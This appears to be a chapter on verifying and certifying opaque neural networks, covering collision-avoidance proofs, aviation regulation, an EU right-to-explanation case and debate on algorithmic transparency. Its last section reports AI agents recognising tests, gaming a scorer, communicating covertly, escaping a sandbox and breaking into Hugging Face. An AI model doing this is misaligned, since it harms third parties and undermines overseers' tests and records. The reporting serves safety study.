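and the drone turns away if *y* is above zero. At these distances it should always turn, so the property to prove is that *y* is above zero for every *x* from 0 to 2. Tests at 0, 1 and 2 kilometres give scores of 2.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so the network passes all three.

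A verifier looks for a counterexample, meaning a distance in that range for which *y* is zero or less. It can check the on and off states case by case.

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Distances where this happens | Score | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | On | 0 to 1.5 | 2.5 − 2*x* | 1.25 to 1.5 |
| On | Off | 1.5 to 2 | 2*x* − 3.5 | 1.5 to 1.75 |
| Off | Off | exactly 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| On | On | none | – | none |

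So the drone would fly straight on if the intruder were between 1.25 and 1.75 kilometres away, which the three tests had missed.

Now suppose that engineers retrain the network and the last term becomes +0.5. In the first case, the score is 3.5 − 2*x*, which is zero or less only if *x* is at least 1.75, but this case covers only distances up to 1.5. In the second, the score is 2*x* − 2.5, which is zero or less only if *x* is at most 1.25, but this case starts at 1.5. At exactly 1.5, the score is 0.5. No case contains a counterexample, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many distances in the range.

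### What Reluplex proved

Each network that Katz and colleagues checked had 300 hidden units, which allows $2^{300}$ combinations of on and off. That is about 2 followed by 90 zeros, far too many to check one at a time. Their program, Reluplex, delays splitting units into separate on and off cases for as long as possible.

1. It treats each unit's total and its output as two separate numbers, and for the moment ignores the rule that connects them.
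2. It finds values that satisfy all the linear equations and would make a counterexample. The simplex method, a standard algorithm from the 1940s, does this efficiently.
3. It picks a unit whose two numbers break the rule, corrects one of them, and repairs whatever that upsets elsewhere.
4. If it has to correct the same unit five times, it splits the problem in two, with the unit on in one half and off in the other.
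5. Along the way, it narrows the range that each number can take. This often shows that a unit can only be on or only be off, so there is no need to split. (In the small example, unit 1 is always off at distances under 1.5 kilometres.)

Katz and colleagues found that after splitting on about 10% of the units, the program could often settle the rest this way. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids enormous running times in the worst case.

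They tested ten properties, some on a single network and some on most of the 45.

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar encounter: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
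| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all | 8 and 3 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large separation in height: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
| Large separation in height after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |
| Consistent advice in a particular region (three properties) | 1 each | Proved | 50, 28 and 6 hours |

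The researchers responded differently to the two kinds of failure. The counterexample for "weak left" was an encounter in which the network's output differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown signs of this, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. They judged the 35 failures in the second row acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so they may keep advising a turn when the intruder is already far away. A counterexample shows that a network conflicts with a written property, but people still have to decide which to change.

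The proofs have other limits. Reluplex rounds its numbers to save time, and Katz and colleagues say their safeguards against rounding errors are not a guarantee. The properties cover only the network's advice, so it would take a further proof to show that following the advice prevents collisions. A faulty speed sensor could also give the network the wrong inputs.

Even so, these results count against the second premise of the opacity argument, that nobody can foresee an opaque system's failures. Waymo's crash record gives a failure rate, but Reluplex can find a specific encounter in which the network will give the wrong advice, or prove that there are none within a given range. Nobody needs to know what the network's hidden units represent for this to work.

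### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Katz's ten properties have since become a routine exercise. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe an annual contest in which programs get 116 seconds for each of 186 checks on the ACAS Xu networks. The best program settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the whole main track, or 94%. The contestants vote on which tasks to include, so this rate may not hold for questions about networks in ordinary use.

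The largest network in the contest, an image classifier called VGG16, has 138 million weights, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. But the checks on it concern tiny changes to a single picture, and some let only one pixel vary. The type of network matters too. Large language models are transformers with billions of weights, while the contest's image-labelling transformers have at most 76,000 because their designers shrank them to make them easier to verify.

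Engineers can also train networks to be easier to prove things about, but many of their correct answers still come without a proof. One such network in the contest labels 84% of a standard set of small pictures correctly. For 66% of the pictures, a verifier can also prove that no brightness change of up to 2 steps out of 255 would make the answer wrong. A version trained to withstand changes of 8 steps labels 57% of the pictures correctly, with proofs for 35% of the full set.

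Verifiers, like other programs, have bugs. Eight of the 13 in the contest, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave only one. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is harder to check, so the organisers hope eventually to require proofs that another program can confirm. Such proofs would be useful for the runner-up, which its developers created in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code, because nobody would have to trust the tool that wrote the verifier.

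### Nobody can write down "pedestrian"

The main limit of the method is that it needs a written property, and faster verifiers would not remove that limit. For ACAS Xu, an engineer can write one in terms of the numbers the network receives, such as the intruder's distance and angle. With invented figures, a property might be that if the intruder is within 2,000 feet and no more than 5 degrees from dead ahead, "clear of conflict" must not have the best score.

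A driverless car's camera supplies perhaps 150,000 brightness values. "Brake if there is a pedestrian ahead" is clear to a person, but to verify that a network follows this rule, someone would have to specify which combinations of those values show a pedestrian. Nobody can do this, because people recognize pedestrians, as they do faces, mostly through tacit knowledge. An engineer who had a complete rule for recognizing pedestrians could run it on the car's computer and might not need a network at all.

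When a concept is hard to state, engineers have a reason to train a network, but no one can prove that the network has learned the concept correctly. The designers of ACAS Xu avoided this problem because they already had the table and trained the networks to save memory. Engineers train a pedestrian detector because they have no table to start from.

One partial substitute is a property called local robustness, which most of the image tasks in the contest use. The engineer starts with one picture and its correct label, and the verifier tries to prove that the label stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Such a proof can rule out the kind of deliberate, invisible alteration that fools many image networks. It doesn't cover a pedestrian in a different photograph, and a useless network that labels every picture "pedestrian" would pass every check that starts from a picture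 of a pedestrian.

Another approach uses a second network to help state the property. In one contest task, a network called a generator draws road scenes with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and another network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier can then check whether the estimate stays close to the chosen distance for a whole range of scenes, so the engineer can write the property in metres instead of pixels. But the proof covers only scenes that the generator, itself a trained network, can draw. If the generator never draws a vehicle lying on its side, the proof gives no information about that case.

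### Requirements traced to code

Aviation regulators normally want more than a good test record for software. Under the main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, developers break down what the aircraft needs into detailed requirements, write code to meet each one, and keep records that link the two. A reviewer can then trace any requirement to its code and tests, or any piece of code back to the requirement it serves. This helps to catch missing functions and ones that nobody asked for. The standard defines five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety, and requires more evidence where a failure would be more serious.

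A trained network does not fit this system, because no engineer chose its weights to meet a requirement. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, says that people cannot directly understand such a design or trace its details to what the aircraft needs. The usual check that tests have run all the code is also nearly useless, because every input runs almost all of a network's code.

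In Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 1* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield gave two reasons why learning systems were hard to certify. Certification assumes that a system will stay the same, and a trained neural network is a black box. Developers can deal with the first problem by fixing the weights before release, as with the ACAS Xu networks. Winfield thought the second might be insoluble for neural networks and suggested using other kinds of AI. Katz and colleagues' paper, which appeared the following month, offers a partial way round it, since they could prove what a network would do without finding out why.

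### What regulators propose instead

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts that requirements may not fully describe what a trained system does. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that the system works reliably within a "declared operational domain", the conditions its developer says it is for. The evidence includes how developers chose and labelled the training data, how the system handles unusual inputs, and how operators will notice if its performance declines after release. EASA also wants explanations, but only at a level that suits the user and situation. For example, a pilot might need to know when not to rely on a system but would have no use for an account of its weights.

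EASA published detailed proposals in November 2025 and a new draft of its guidance in June 2026. According to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025), the agency planned a second set of proposals for 2026 to apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

In a 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes AI systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use, and proposes starting with uses where a failure would do little harm. It also advises against describing AI as though it were a person, partly to keep it clear that people are responsible for what AI does.

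SAE International and EUROCAE have been working on a joint standard that developers could use to satisfy regulators. The August 2025 draft covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before release, and it excludes functions at the two highest levels, A and B. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee was aiming to publish in 2026. The committee's presentation describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", which is much closer to a statistical test than to tracing requirements through code.

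The limit on levels is a cautious version of the opacity argument's third premise, that people must be able to foresee how a safety-critical part could fail. It allows trained networks where a failure would be serious but probably not deadly, and excludes them where a failure could kill people. Bad advice from ACAS Xu could send a drone into an airliner, so the limit would probably exclude its networks, even though engineers have proved more about them than about almost any other network. Strong proofs could arguably justify raising the limit, but they would have to cover far more than ten properties.

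### How regulators approve pilots

No regulator has traced a pilot's judgement to a written requirement. In the United States, an airline captain must normally have 1,500 flying hours, pass written and practical tests and regular simulator checks, and have a medical examination every six months from the age of 40. The captain flies with a second pilot, and recorders store what the crew say and what the aircraft does.

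Most of these measures address known ways that pilots can fail. The medical examination checks for heart disease, and the second pilot can take over if the first collapses or makes a mistake. In a simulator, an examiner can start an engine fire during take-off, which most pilots will never experience in a real aircraft. Investigators can use the recorders to study failures that nobody expected.

In July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo plane collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing 71 people. The airliner's collision-avoidance system had told its crew to climb, but an air traffic controller told them to descend, and they did. The cargo plane's crew were also descending, as their own system had told them to. After the collision, international rules were clarified so that pilots should follow the system if a controller contradicts it. So in this one situation aviation already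 puts a machine's advice ahead of a person's, although engineers wrote that system's rules by hand.

Much of this could carry over to networks. The 10 million simulated encounters were a far longer simulator test than any pilot could take, and an aircraft can record a network's inputs and outputs. EASA's declared operational domain is like a pilot's licence, which covers only certain types of aircraft and flying conditions. The second pilot is harder to replicate, because networks of different designs tend to miss the same things. A pilot can also respond to something their training didn't cover, such as smoke from the intruder's engine, whereas ACAS Xu receives only its seven inputs.

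Katz and colleagues proved that, within the distances, angles and speeds they specified, 42 networks would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was directly ahead. No examination can prove that a pilot will never fly straight towards an aircraft in that position.

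## A refused phone contract and the duty to give reasons

A proof that a network will never give a certain kind of bad advice helps to show that the network is safe, but people who lose out from a decision usually want to know why it went against them. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had rated her a poor risk. She asked why, and her case reached the European Union's highest court. The case is also a useful test for a dispute among philosophers over whether people demand more openness from machines than from each other.

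### What the credit firm told her

The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) refers to the customer only as CK. The credit check came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells such assessments. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the credit check. The firm challenged the order in court, arguing that anything beyond what it had already told her was a trade secret.

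The firm had told her that it gave certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". In 2019 a federal court held that this did not let her understand how the firm had reached her score. The ruling was final, but the city council of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that the firm had done enough. She learned nothing more, so she went to court again.

The firm's account also seemed untrue. The score it had sent her showed very good credit, yet the phone company had rejected her on the grounds that she couldn't afford €10 a month.

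The Vienna court asked an expert what the firm should disclose. The expert's list included the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different people received the same value. To let her check this, the firm would also have to list the scores it calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

### What the Court of Justice required

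Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. Exceptions include decisions that a contract requires or that the person has consented to. In those two cases, the person can still give her own view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. She can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

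Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions* explains that, under a 2023 Court of Justice ruling, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when dealing with a customer. A credit firm whose score is used this way therefore can't argue that it only supplied a number and the phone company made the decision.

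In CK's case, the court held that she has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm *actually* applied to her data. It reasoned that she cannot sensibly contest a decision unless she understands the reasons for it. She has to be able to tell which of her data the firm used. The Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must also be able to tell how the firm used them. The firm cannot excuse itself by saying that the calculation is too complex. If its real assessment differed from the one it sent her, it has to explain the difference.

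The court suggested that the firm might tell her how far different data would have changed the result. It did not require the firm to describe every step of the calculation, and it held that handing over a formula would not be enough, because neither would be concise or intelligible.

An invented example shows why this could be more useful. Suppose the firm scores three facts about each person out of 100 and requires an average of at least 60. CK gets 40 for her age, 20 for her address and 90 for paying past bills, which averages 50. She could do nothing with the fact that all three counted equally. But if she learned that an address score of 50 would have raised her average to 60, she could check whether the firm had the right address. She could also argue that where she lives is a poor guide to whether she pays.

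The court held that if the firm claims trade secrecy, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not keep a general rule that trade secrets override the customer's access to information.

The judgment does not mention neural networks. The score was opaque to CK because the firm kept its workings secret, though it could presumably have explained them. Because complexity is no excuse, a firm that used a neural network would have the same duty but might find it much harder to fulfil.

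### The AI Act, officials and shop managers

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a further right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including most that assess people's credit, to make a decision that seriously affects someone. That person can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike the GDPR right, it does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help a customer whose application a clerk rejected after looking at a score. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

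The original date for this was August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Credit scoring falls under the December 2027 date. Article 86 applies only to systems that count as high-risk, so it will probably have little practical effect before then.

If a shop manager had talked to CK for five minutes and turned her down, he generally would not have had to say why, since a business can usually choose its customers as long as it does not discriminate on grounds such as sex or ethnic origin. An Austrian official who rejects an application, by contrast, generally has to give reasons in writing. So European law is stricter with an automated credit check than with a shop manager, though not obviously stricter than with an official.

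American law on lending treats people and machines more alike. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a rejected applicant is entitled to the specific main reasons, whether a loan officer or a scoring system turned her down. The official commentary on the rules says these reasons must be factors the lender actually considered. A regulator can check this for a scoring system by running it again, but for a loan officer's decision it may have only the officer's word and a file.

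### The case for a single standard

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) support a legal right to an explanation, but they object to requiring that the explanation expose an algorithm's inner workings, a demand nobody makes of people.

1. People who give reasons for a decision do not reveal the mental process behind it, and are often mistaken about that process.
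2. Others nevertheless accept such reasons as a justification, even from judges and officials.
3. It is possible to give reasons of a similar kind for an algorithm's output.
4. How much openness people demand should depend on what is at stake, and not on whether a person or a machine decides.
5. So reasons of this kind should be enough for algorithms too.

One researcher, quoted in support of the claim about people, thinks they base much of their decision-making on the first few seconds, so a well-dressed young applicant is more likely to get a loan than an unshaven one. Judges do better, since they can say how much weight they gave each factor when sentencing. But nobody can see how a judge settled on those weights, and appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable.

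Zerilli and colleagues describe the right kind of explanation using three stances from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. One can explain behaviour by physics and chemistry (the physical stance), by how the parts work together (the design stance), or by beliefs and desires (the intentional stance). An explanation from the intentional stance might be that the shop manager thought CK might not pay and did not want the loss. People normally justify what they do in this way, and a list of the manager's brain states would not help CK.

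They suggest algorithmic counterparts, with examples from car insurance. An insurer could tell a driver which facts counted for or against her and how strongly. It could also tell her that she would have had the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night. The Court of Justice later suggested this kind of explanation for CK, so the philosophers and the court largely agree on her case. Dun & Bradstreet did not meet even the undemanding standard that Zerilli and colleagues describe for people, because "equal weighting" gave CK no reason for the refusal.

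Some critics say that one algorithm can affect millions of people, while a clerk affects a few. Zerilli and colleagues reply that a supreme court's rulings also bind millions, and that decisions affecting more people require more openness because the stakes are higher, whether a person or an algorithm makes them.

The weaker step is the appeal to what people accept. Customers may put up with a manager's vague reasons because they have no choice, which would not make the reasons good enough. People also trust passport officers to match strangers' faces, but the officers' error rates suggest that people trust them too much. A single standard could therefore mean asking more of managers. Zerilli and colleagues also allow that a stricter standard for machines would probably be fair if machines could become far more accurate and less biased than people.

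Their argument counts against the demand that every refused customer get an explanation of how an algorithm works internally, but it does not show that ordinary reasons are enough for everyone who has to deal with the system.

### Why the manager seems easier to understand

Zerilli and colleagues suspected that people overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner tested a similar idea in *The Human Black-Box*, using an older finding that people often think they know how a device works until they have to explain it.

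Three experiments each had about 400 participants, recruited online. Each participant rated how well they understood the way either a human or an algorithm makes a decision, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Half gave their rating straight away, and half first had to explain the process in detail.

| Decision | Human, no explanation first | Algorithm, no explanation first | Human, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
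|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk that a defendant reoffends | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Job applicant's video interview | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Disease in an MRI scan | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

People who had not yet tried to explain how the decisions were made felt they understood the judge, recruiter or radiologist much better than the algorithm. People who had tried rated their understanding of both lower, but the drop was roughly two to three times as large for the human.

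Bonezzi and colleagues think this happens because people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another person does it the same way. In another experiment, they told one group of participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a defendant will reoffend, and told a second group that people find it very hard. Participants rated their understanding of a judge or an algorithm before and after explaining it. For the judge, ratings fell by 1.38 points in the first group and 0.48 in the second. For the algorithm, they fell by 0.72 and 0.91, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

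In another experiment, participants who first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist showed a much smaller drop than the rest, 0.36 points compared with 1.06. Writing about how they differed from an algorithm had no clear effect.

This may help explain why a customer would take a refusal from a manager more calmly than one from a computer, but it doesn't show that she would be wrong to. The experiments measured how well people *felt* they understood a decision, and Bonezzi and colleagues simply assume that humans and algorithms are both black boxes. Imagining yourself in someone else's place can be a decent way to predict what they will do. People tend to misidentify the same images, for example, so someone with no idea how radiologists read scans might still guess fairly well which scans they would find hard.

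### Explaining a design

In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) reply to Zerilli and colleagues with two arguments for holding algorithms to a higher standard. One, which they call the argument from determination, starts with the 2018 crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max. Software on the aircraft adjusted the angle of its nose based on readings from a single sensor. The sensor failed, the software pushed the nose down, and 189 people died.

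From the intentional stance, the software "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. An investigator who stopped at that explanation would miss the fault, which was that the design relied on one sensor.

1. People should make important decisions as transparent as they reasonably can.
2. Some failures make sense only when someone explains the design.
3. Engineers can often inspect an algorithm's design and change it, but nobody can do the same with a brain.
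4. So algorithms should normally meet a higher standard, which includes explanations of their design.

Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that explanations like this sometimes fit human behavior too. If a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily, the disorder explains it better than a supposed wish to insult people. But usually nobody can trace a person's decision to the wiring of their brain.

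Boeing's engineers wrote their software's rules and could read them, but knowing the design of a large neural network explains little about a particular output. The premise about inspecting algorithms is therefore weakest for the most opaque systems. A weaker version still holds, because engineers can at least rerun a network, alter it and test the altered copy. That is enough to justify asking more of a network's makers after a failure.

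CK's case contained a similar small puzzle, because a customer with "very good" credit was treated as a bad risk. Someone with access to the firm's system needed to find out why, though CK didn't need to read the code herself.

Günther and Kasirzadeh mention another possible reason for a higher standard in a footnote but do not pursue it. People have a right to privacy that machines lack. A company can record everything its scoring program does, but it could not decently record the manager's thoughts.

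### When there are no reasons to give

Their other argument concerns what they call proper black boxes. Dennett allows an explanation in terms of beliefs only if it reliably predicts what a system will do. Günther and Kasirzadeh imagine an image network that detects dogs partly by combining the values of certain pixels like this:

$$x_1^7 \cdot \frac{1}{x_2^3} \cdot x_4 \cdot \sqrt[3]{x_5}$$

No ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to this quantity. Knowing that the network would have found a dog in one picture if pixel 2 had been blue would not help anyone predict its answer for the next picture. A second program could produce a simpler explanation that sounds sensible, but people could not tell whether it matched how the network reached its answer. Rudin makes the same complaint about explanations of black boxes. So the kind of explanation Zerilli and colleagues want isn't available,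 and Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people must ask for an explanation of the design instead.

The first half of this argument is persuasive for images, but the conclusion is less so. Explaining the design of such a network would mean describing its layers and weights, which nobody can interpret either. If we have neither ordinary reasons nor a design we can interpret, we can either rely on tests or not use the network. The claim that nobody can check a simpler explanation may also go too far, since one can at least count how often the explanation predicts the network's output on new pictures.

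The argument has less force for CK, because credit data consist of named items such as age and address. Even if a network combined them in an unreadable way, the firm could change her address in the input and see whether the answer changed. The firm could then tell her something true about her own case, though it might not hold for her neighbour, because the effect of an address in a network can depend on the rest of the person's data. In a simple average, ten more points for an address always have the same effect.

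### Reasons that bind the person who gives them

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, thinks that this comparison leaves out what happens after somebody gives a reason. Suppose a recruiter rejects an applicant and says it was for lack of experience. If she then hires someone with less, her colleagues will complain that she is inconsistent. People learn to expect such complaints, so they try to act on the reasons they have given. A reason invented on the spot can therefore become a real cause of later decisions.

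Software that explains a black box usually has no such effect. One well-known program, LIME, makes small changes to an input and records how the output changes. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results and reports the factors with the largest weights. For a system that diagnoses illness, it might report "sneeze, headache, no fatigue, so flu". This report does not change how the diagnostic system works.

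Peters gives the example of a system that predicts reoffending from ethnicity. Ethnicity and age are correlated in the records, so the program that explains the system's predictions wrongly attributes them to age. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices. A judge who gave the same false explanation would be under pressure to start using age.

His argument depends on three premises: that giving a reason commits people to it, that they mostly keep that commitment, and that explanation programs have no similar influence on the systems they explain. He concludes that human decisions can often be considerably more transparent than an algorithm's.

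Some of his evidence comes from the choice-blindness experiments, in which people defended a choice they had not made. When participants later chose between the same two faces again, they tended to pick the one they had defended. In a 2018 study, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues misled people about their own ratings of a political statement. Many then argued for the opposite of their original view, and a week later their attitudes still differed from those they had started with, especially if they had given reasons.

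These studies show that people stick to a choice or an attitude, but not that they apply a stated reason consistently to new cases, as the recruiter would have to. Peters infers this consistency partly from how rarely people accuse each other of inconsistency. But few people see enough of a recruiter's decisions to notice whether they are inconsistent. Peters acknowledges that nobody has directly compared how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions.

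The bigger difficulty, at least for CK, is that the refusal has already happened. If the shop manager told her that the reason was her lack of a steady income, he might apply that rule more carefully to the next customer, but she still wouldn't know whether it was why he had refused her. A company can also commit itself to a rule without relying on its software. If Dun & Bradstreet announced that it ignored customers' addresses, a regulator could test the claim and order the firm to comply.

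Peters is right that giving reasons can make people more predictable, and that a plausible explanation from a machine can lead to unwarranted trust. The gain in predictability will be largest where colleagues or courts check a person's reasons against later decisions. Peters suggests medicine and the law as examples, but a phone shop probably lacks this kind of checking.

### Equally opaque, but not equally safe

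Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, is willing to grant that people and machines are equally opaque. He thinks that nothing follows from it. He reduces the argument of Zerilli and colleagues to two premises:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.

Hill rejects the second. He argues that people can live with human opacity because the hidden processes in human minds are much the same from person to person and change slowly. AI systems learn from very different data and have different goals, and developers replace them quickly. He gives the extreme example of the fear that an AI system might follow its instructions in a strange way that destroys humanity, such as turning everything into paper clips. No human official would do that, even if we know little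 about how officials think.

He also gives a more ordinary example. Human racism takes familiar forms, so people have some idea where to look for it. An AI system might discriminate in new ways and give acceptable-sounding reasons that conceal it.

Hill does not regard this as a double standard, because he thinks the openness we should demand of any decision-maker depends on how stable, uniform and safe its hidden processes are. If new kinds of human being appeared every few months, with unfamiliar aims and unpredictable minds, it would be reasonable to demand more openness from them too.

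He overstates how safe human minds are, since people have started wars and sent innocent defendants to prison. A network with fixed weights is also more stable than a tired manager in one respect, because it gives identical applicants identical scores. Neither point is enough to defend the premise he attacks, because even when two systems are equally hard to explain, people can have much better grounds to expect one of them to behave well. A driving examiner relies on such grounds when she passes a learner after 40 minutes.

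But his conclusion that AI should be more transparent follows only if transparency would reveal the danger better than other methods would. Engineers found dangerous advice from the collision-avoidance networks by searching for counterexamples, without any explanation of why the networks gave it. Hill's warning about plausible reasons suggests that explanations of the kind Zerilli and colleagues recommend could even make matters worse.

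Hill's argument gives CK a reason to look beyond her own refusal. If the manager was put off by her clothes, she would recognise the prejudice and could try another shop. A scoring firm might mark people down for an odd combination of age, sex and address that no human prejudice has ever picked out, and then send the same score to every phone company she tried. She would be unlikely to discover this from an honest explanation of her own case, but a regulator comparing thousands of scores might.

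### Justifying a decision and making a system safe

A company that refuses someone a phone contract owes that person an explanation of the decision. It has met this duty if she can understand the reason, check it and challenge it. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* treats decisions without explanations as a moral concern in their own right. Safety, by contrast, concerns everyone a system could harm. It depends on how often the system will fail and in what conditions, which engineers need to know before anyone uses it.

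The duty to give reasons is separate from the demand for reliability. Even if a credit model is right about 99 customers in 100, the firm still has to tell CK why the model marked her down, and its accuracy would be no defence if the reason was her sex. Investigators may also be able to explain a crash completely, as with the 737 Max, but that does not undo the deaths. CK could contest her refusal and perhaps get her phone, whereas an appeal cannot undo the injuries of a pedestrian hit by a car that failed to brake.

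Article 86 reflects this difference. It leaves out AI systems that serve as safety components in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas and electricity, although the Act classes them as high-risk. Other duties in the Act cover the accuracy and robustness of those systems.

The two demands are easy to confuse. In 2018 a House of Lords committee argued that regulators must be able to insist on more transparent AI in certain safety-critical areas, even at some loss of accuracy. Zerilli and colleagues report that its examples included law and finance as well as medicine. A refused loan can do serious harm, but giving up accuracy for readability is a more serious decision when errors can kill people. It might still be worthwhile, as it arguably was for the pneumonia model, where the readable rule revealed a danger that did not show up in the test scores.

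Hill's objection applies to safety-critical use almost unchanged, because it was already about danger. So does the argument from determination, since accident investigators need to know how a system failed in order to repair it. The principle that standards should depend on the stakes also applies, but it gives little support for putting a poorly tested network in an aircraft, because pilots already have to meet high standards.

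The argument about proper black boxes matters less here than it first seems. A driverless car's network may have no humanly understandable reason for classifying some pattern of pixels as a pedestrian, but pedestrians don't need one as long as there is good evidence that the car will stop.

Airline crews use the kind of commitment Peters describes. Before landing, they agree aloud on the height at which they will abandon the approach if they cannot see the runway. If the captain descends below that height without seeing the runway, the other pilot knows something is wrong and can take over. When a separate program explains a black box's decisions, a departure from the stated reason gives a supervisor no such warning, because the black box was never following that reason.

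## AI agents in 2026: relying on a system that may mislead

Pomerleau's steering network would have swerved at the bridge no matter who was watching, and the collision-avoidance networks give the same advice in a simulator as they would in the air. Such systems make mistakes, but nothing in their training rewarded them for looking safer than they are. It is less clear that this is true of AI agents, which are language models that use tools, such as a web browser, and work through long tasks without a person directing each step. In 2026 developers caught agents cheating on tests and tampering with the records of their actions.

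### Passing a test by recognising it

A machine can behave better during a test without being intelligent. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that cheated emissions tests, but a language model could learn a similar trick without anyone programming it. Training strengthens whatever behavior scores well, so a model that can distinguish a test from ordinary use may learn to behave differently in the two.

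Suppose an agent does something harmful in 1% of the situations it meets in ordinary use. Suppose it also recognises a share *q* of its tests and behaves perfectly in those. The chance that it gets through *n* tests without doing harm is

$$\big(1 - 0.01(1-q)\big)^n$$

Suppose an agent would act dangerously in 1 task in 100, but behaves safely whenever it recognises a test. If it never recognises a test, it has only about a 5% chance of producing 300 clean results, so those results are good evidence of safety. If it recognises nine tests in ten, that chance rises to 74%, and testers would need about 3,000 clean results for equally good evidence. If it recognises every test, no number of clean results is enough. The calculation for driverless taxis didn't need *q*, the probability of recognising a test, because a taxi drives the same way whether or not anyone is counting its crashes.

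### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack software. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test and ran the models as agents in an environment it had tried to seal off from the internet. Some of the agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that they downloaded four private code repositories.

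OpenAI invited three outside investigators to study what the agents had done and why. Two came from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on a public model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

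Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198.

Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. In their messages, however, they assumed that an automatic scorer would read the record of each agent's actions and reject any answer obtained improperly. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this check, although OpenAI's version of the test did not include it. Their search for information about the scorer led to the attack on Hugging Face.

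OpenAI had earlier warnings. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff who investigated traced it to agents exchanging messages but advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI did not notice the activity behind the July break-in until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

### What the agents wrote about their reasons

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, which included each agent's chain of thought. They used another model to label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Each agent could give more than one reason.

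| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

From these reasons, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke in more to learn about the scorer than to steal solutions. The Decoder had reported that stealing solutions was the motive, based on OpenAI's first account. The later conclusion fits the agents' situation, since many had already decided that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

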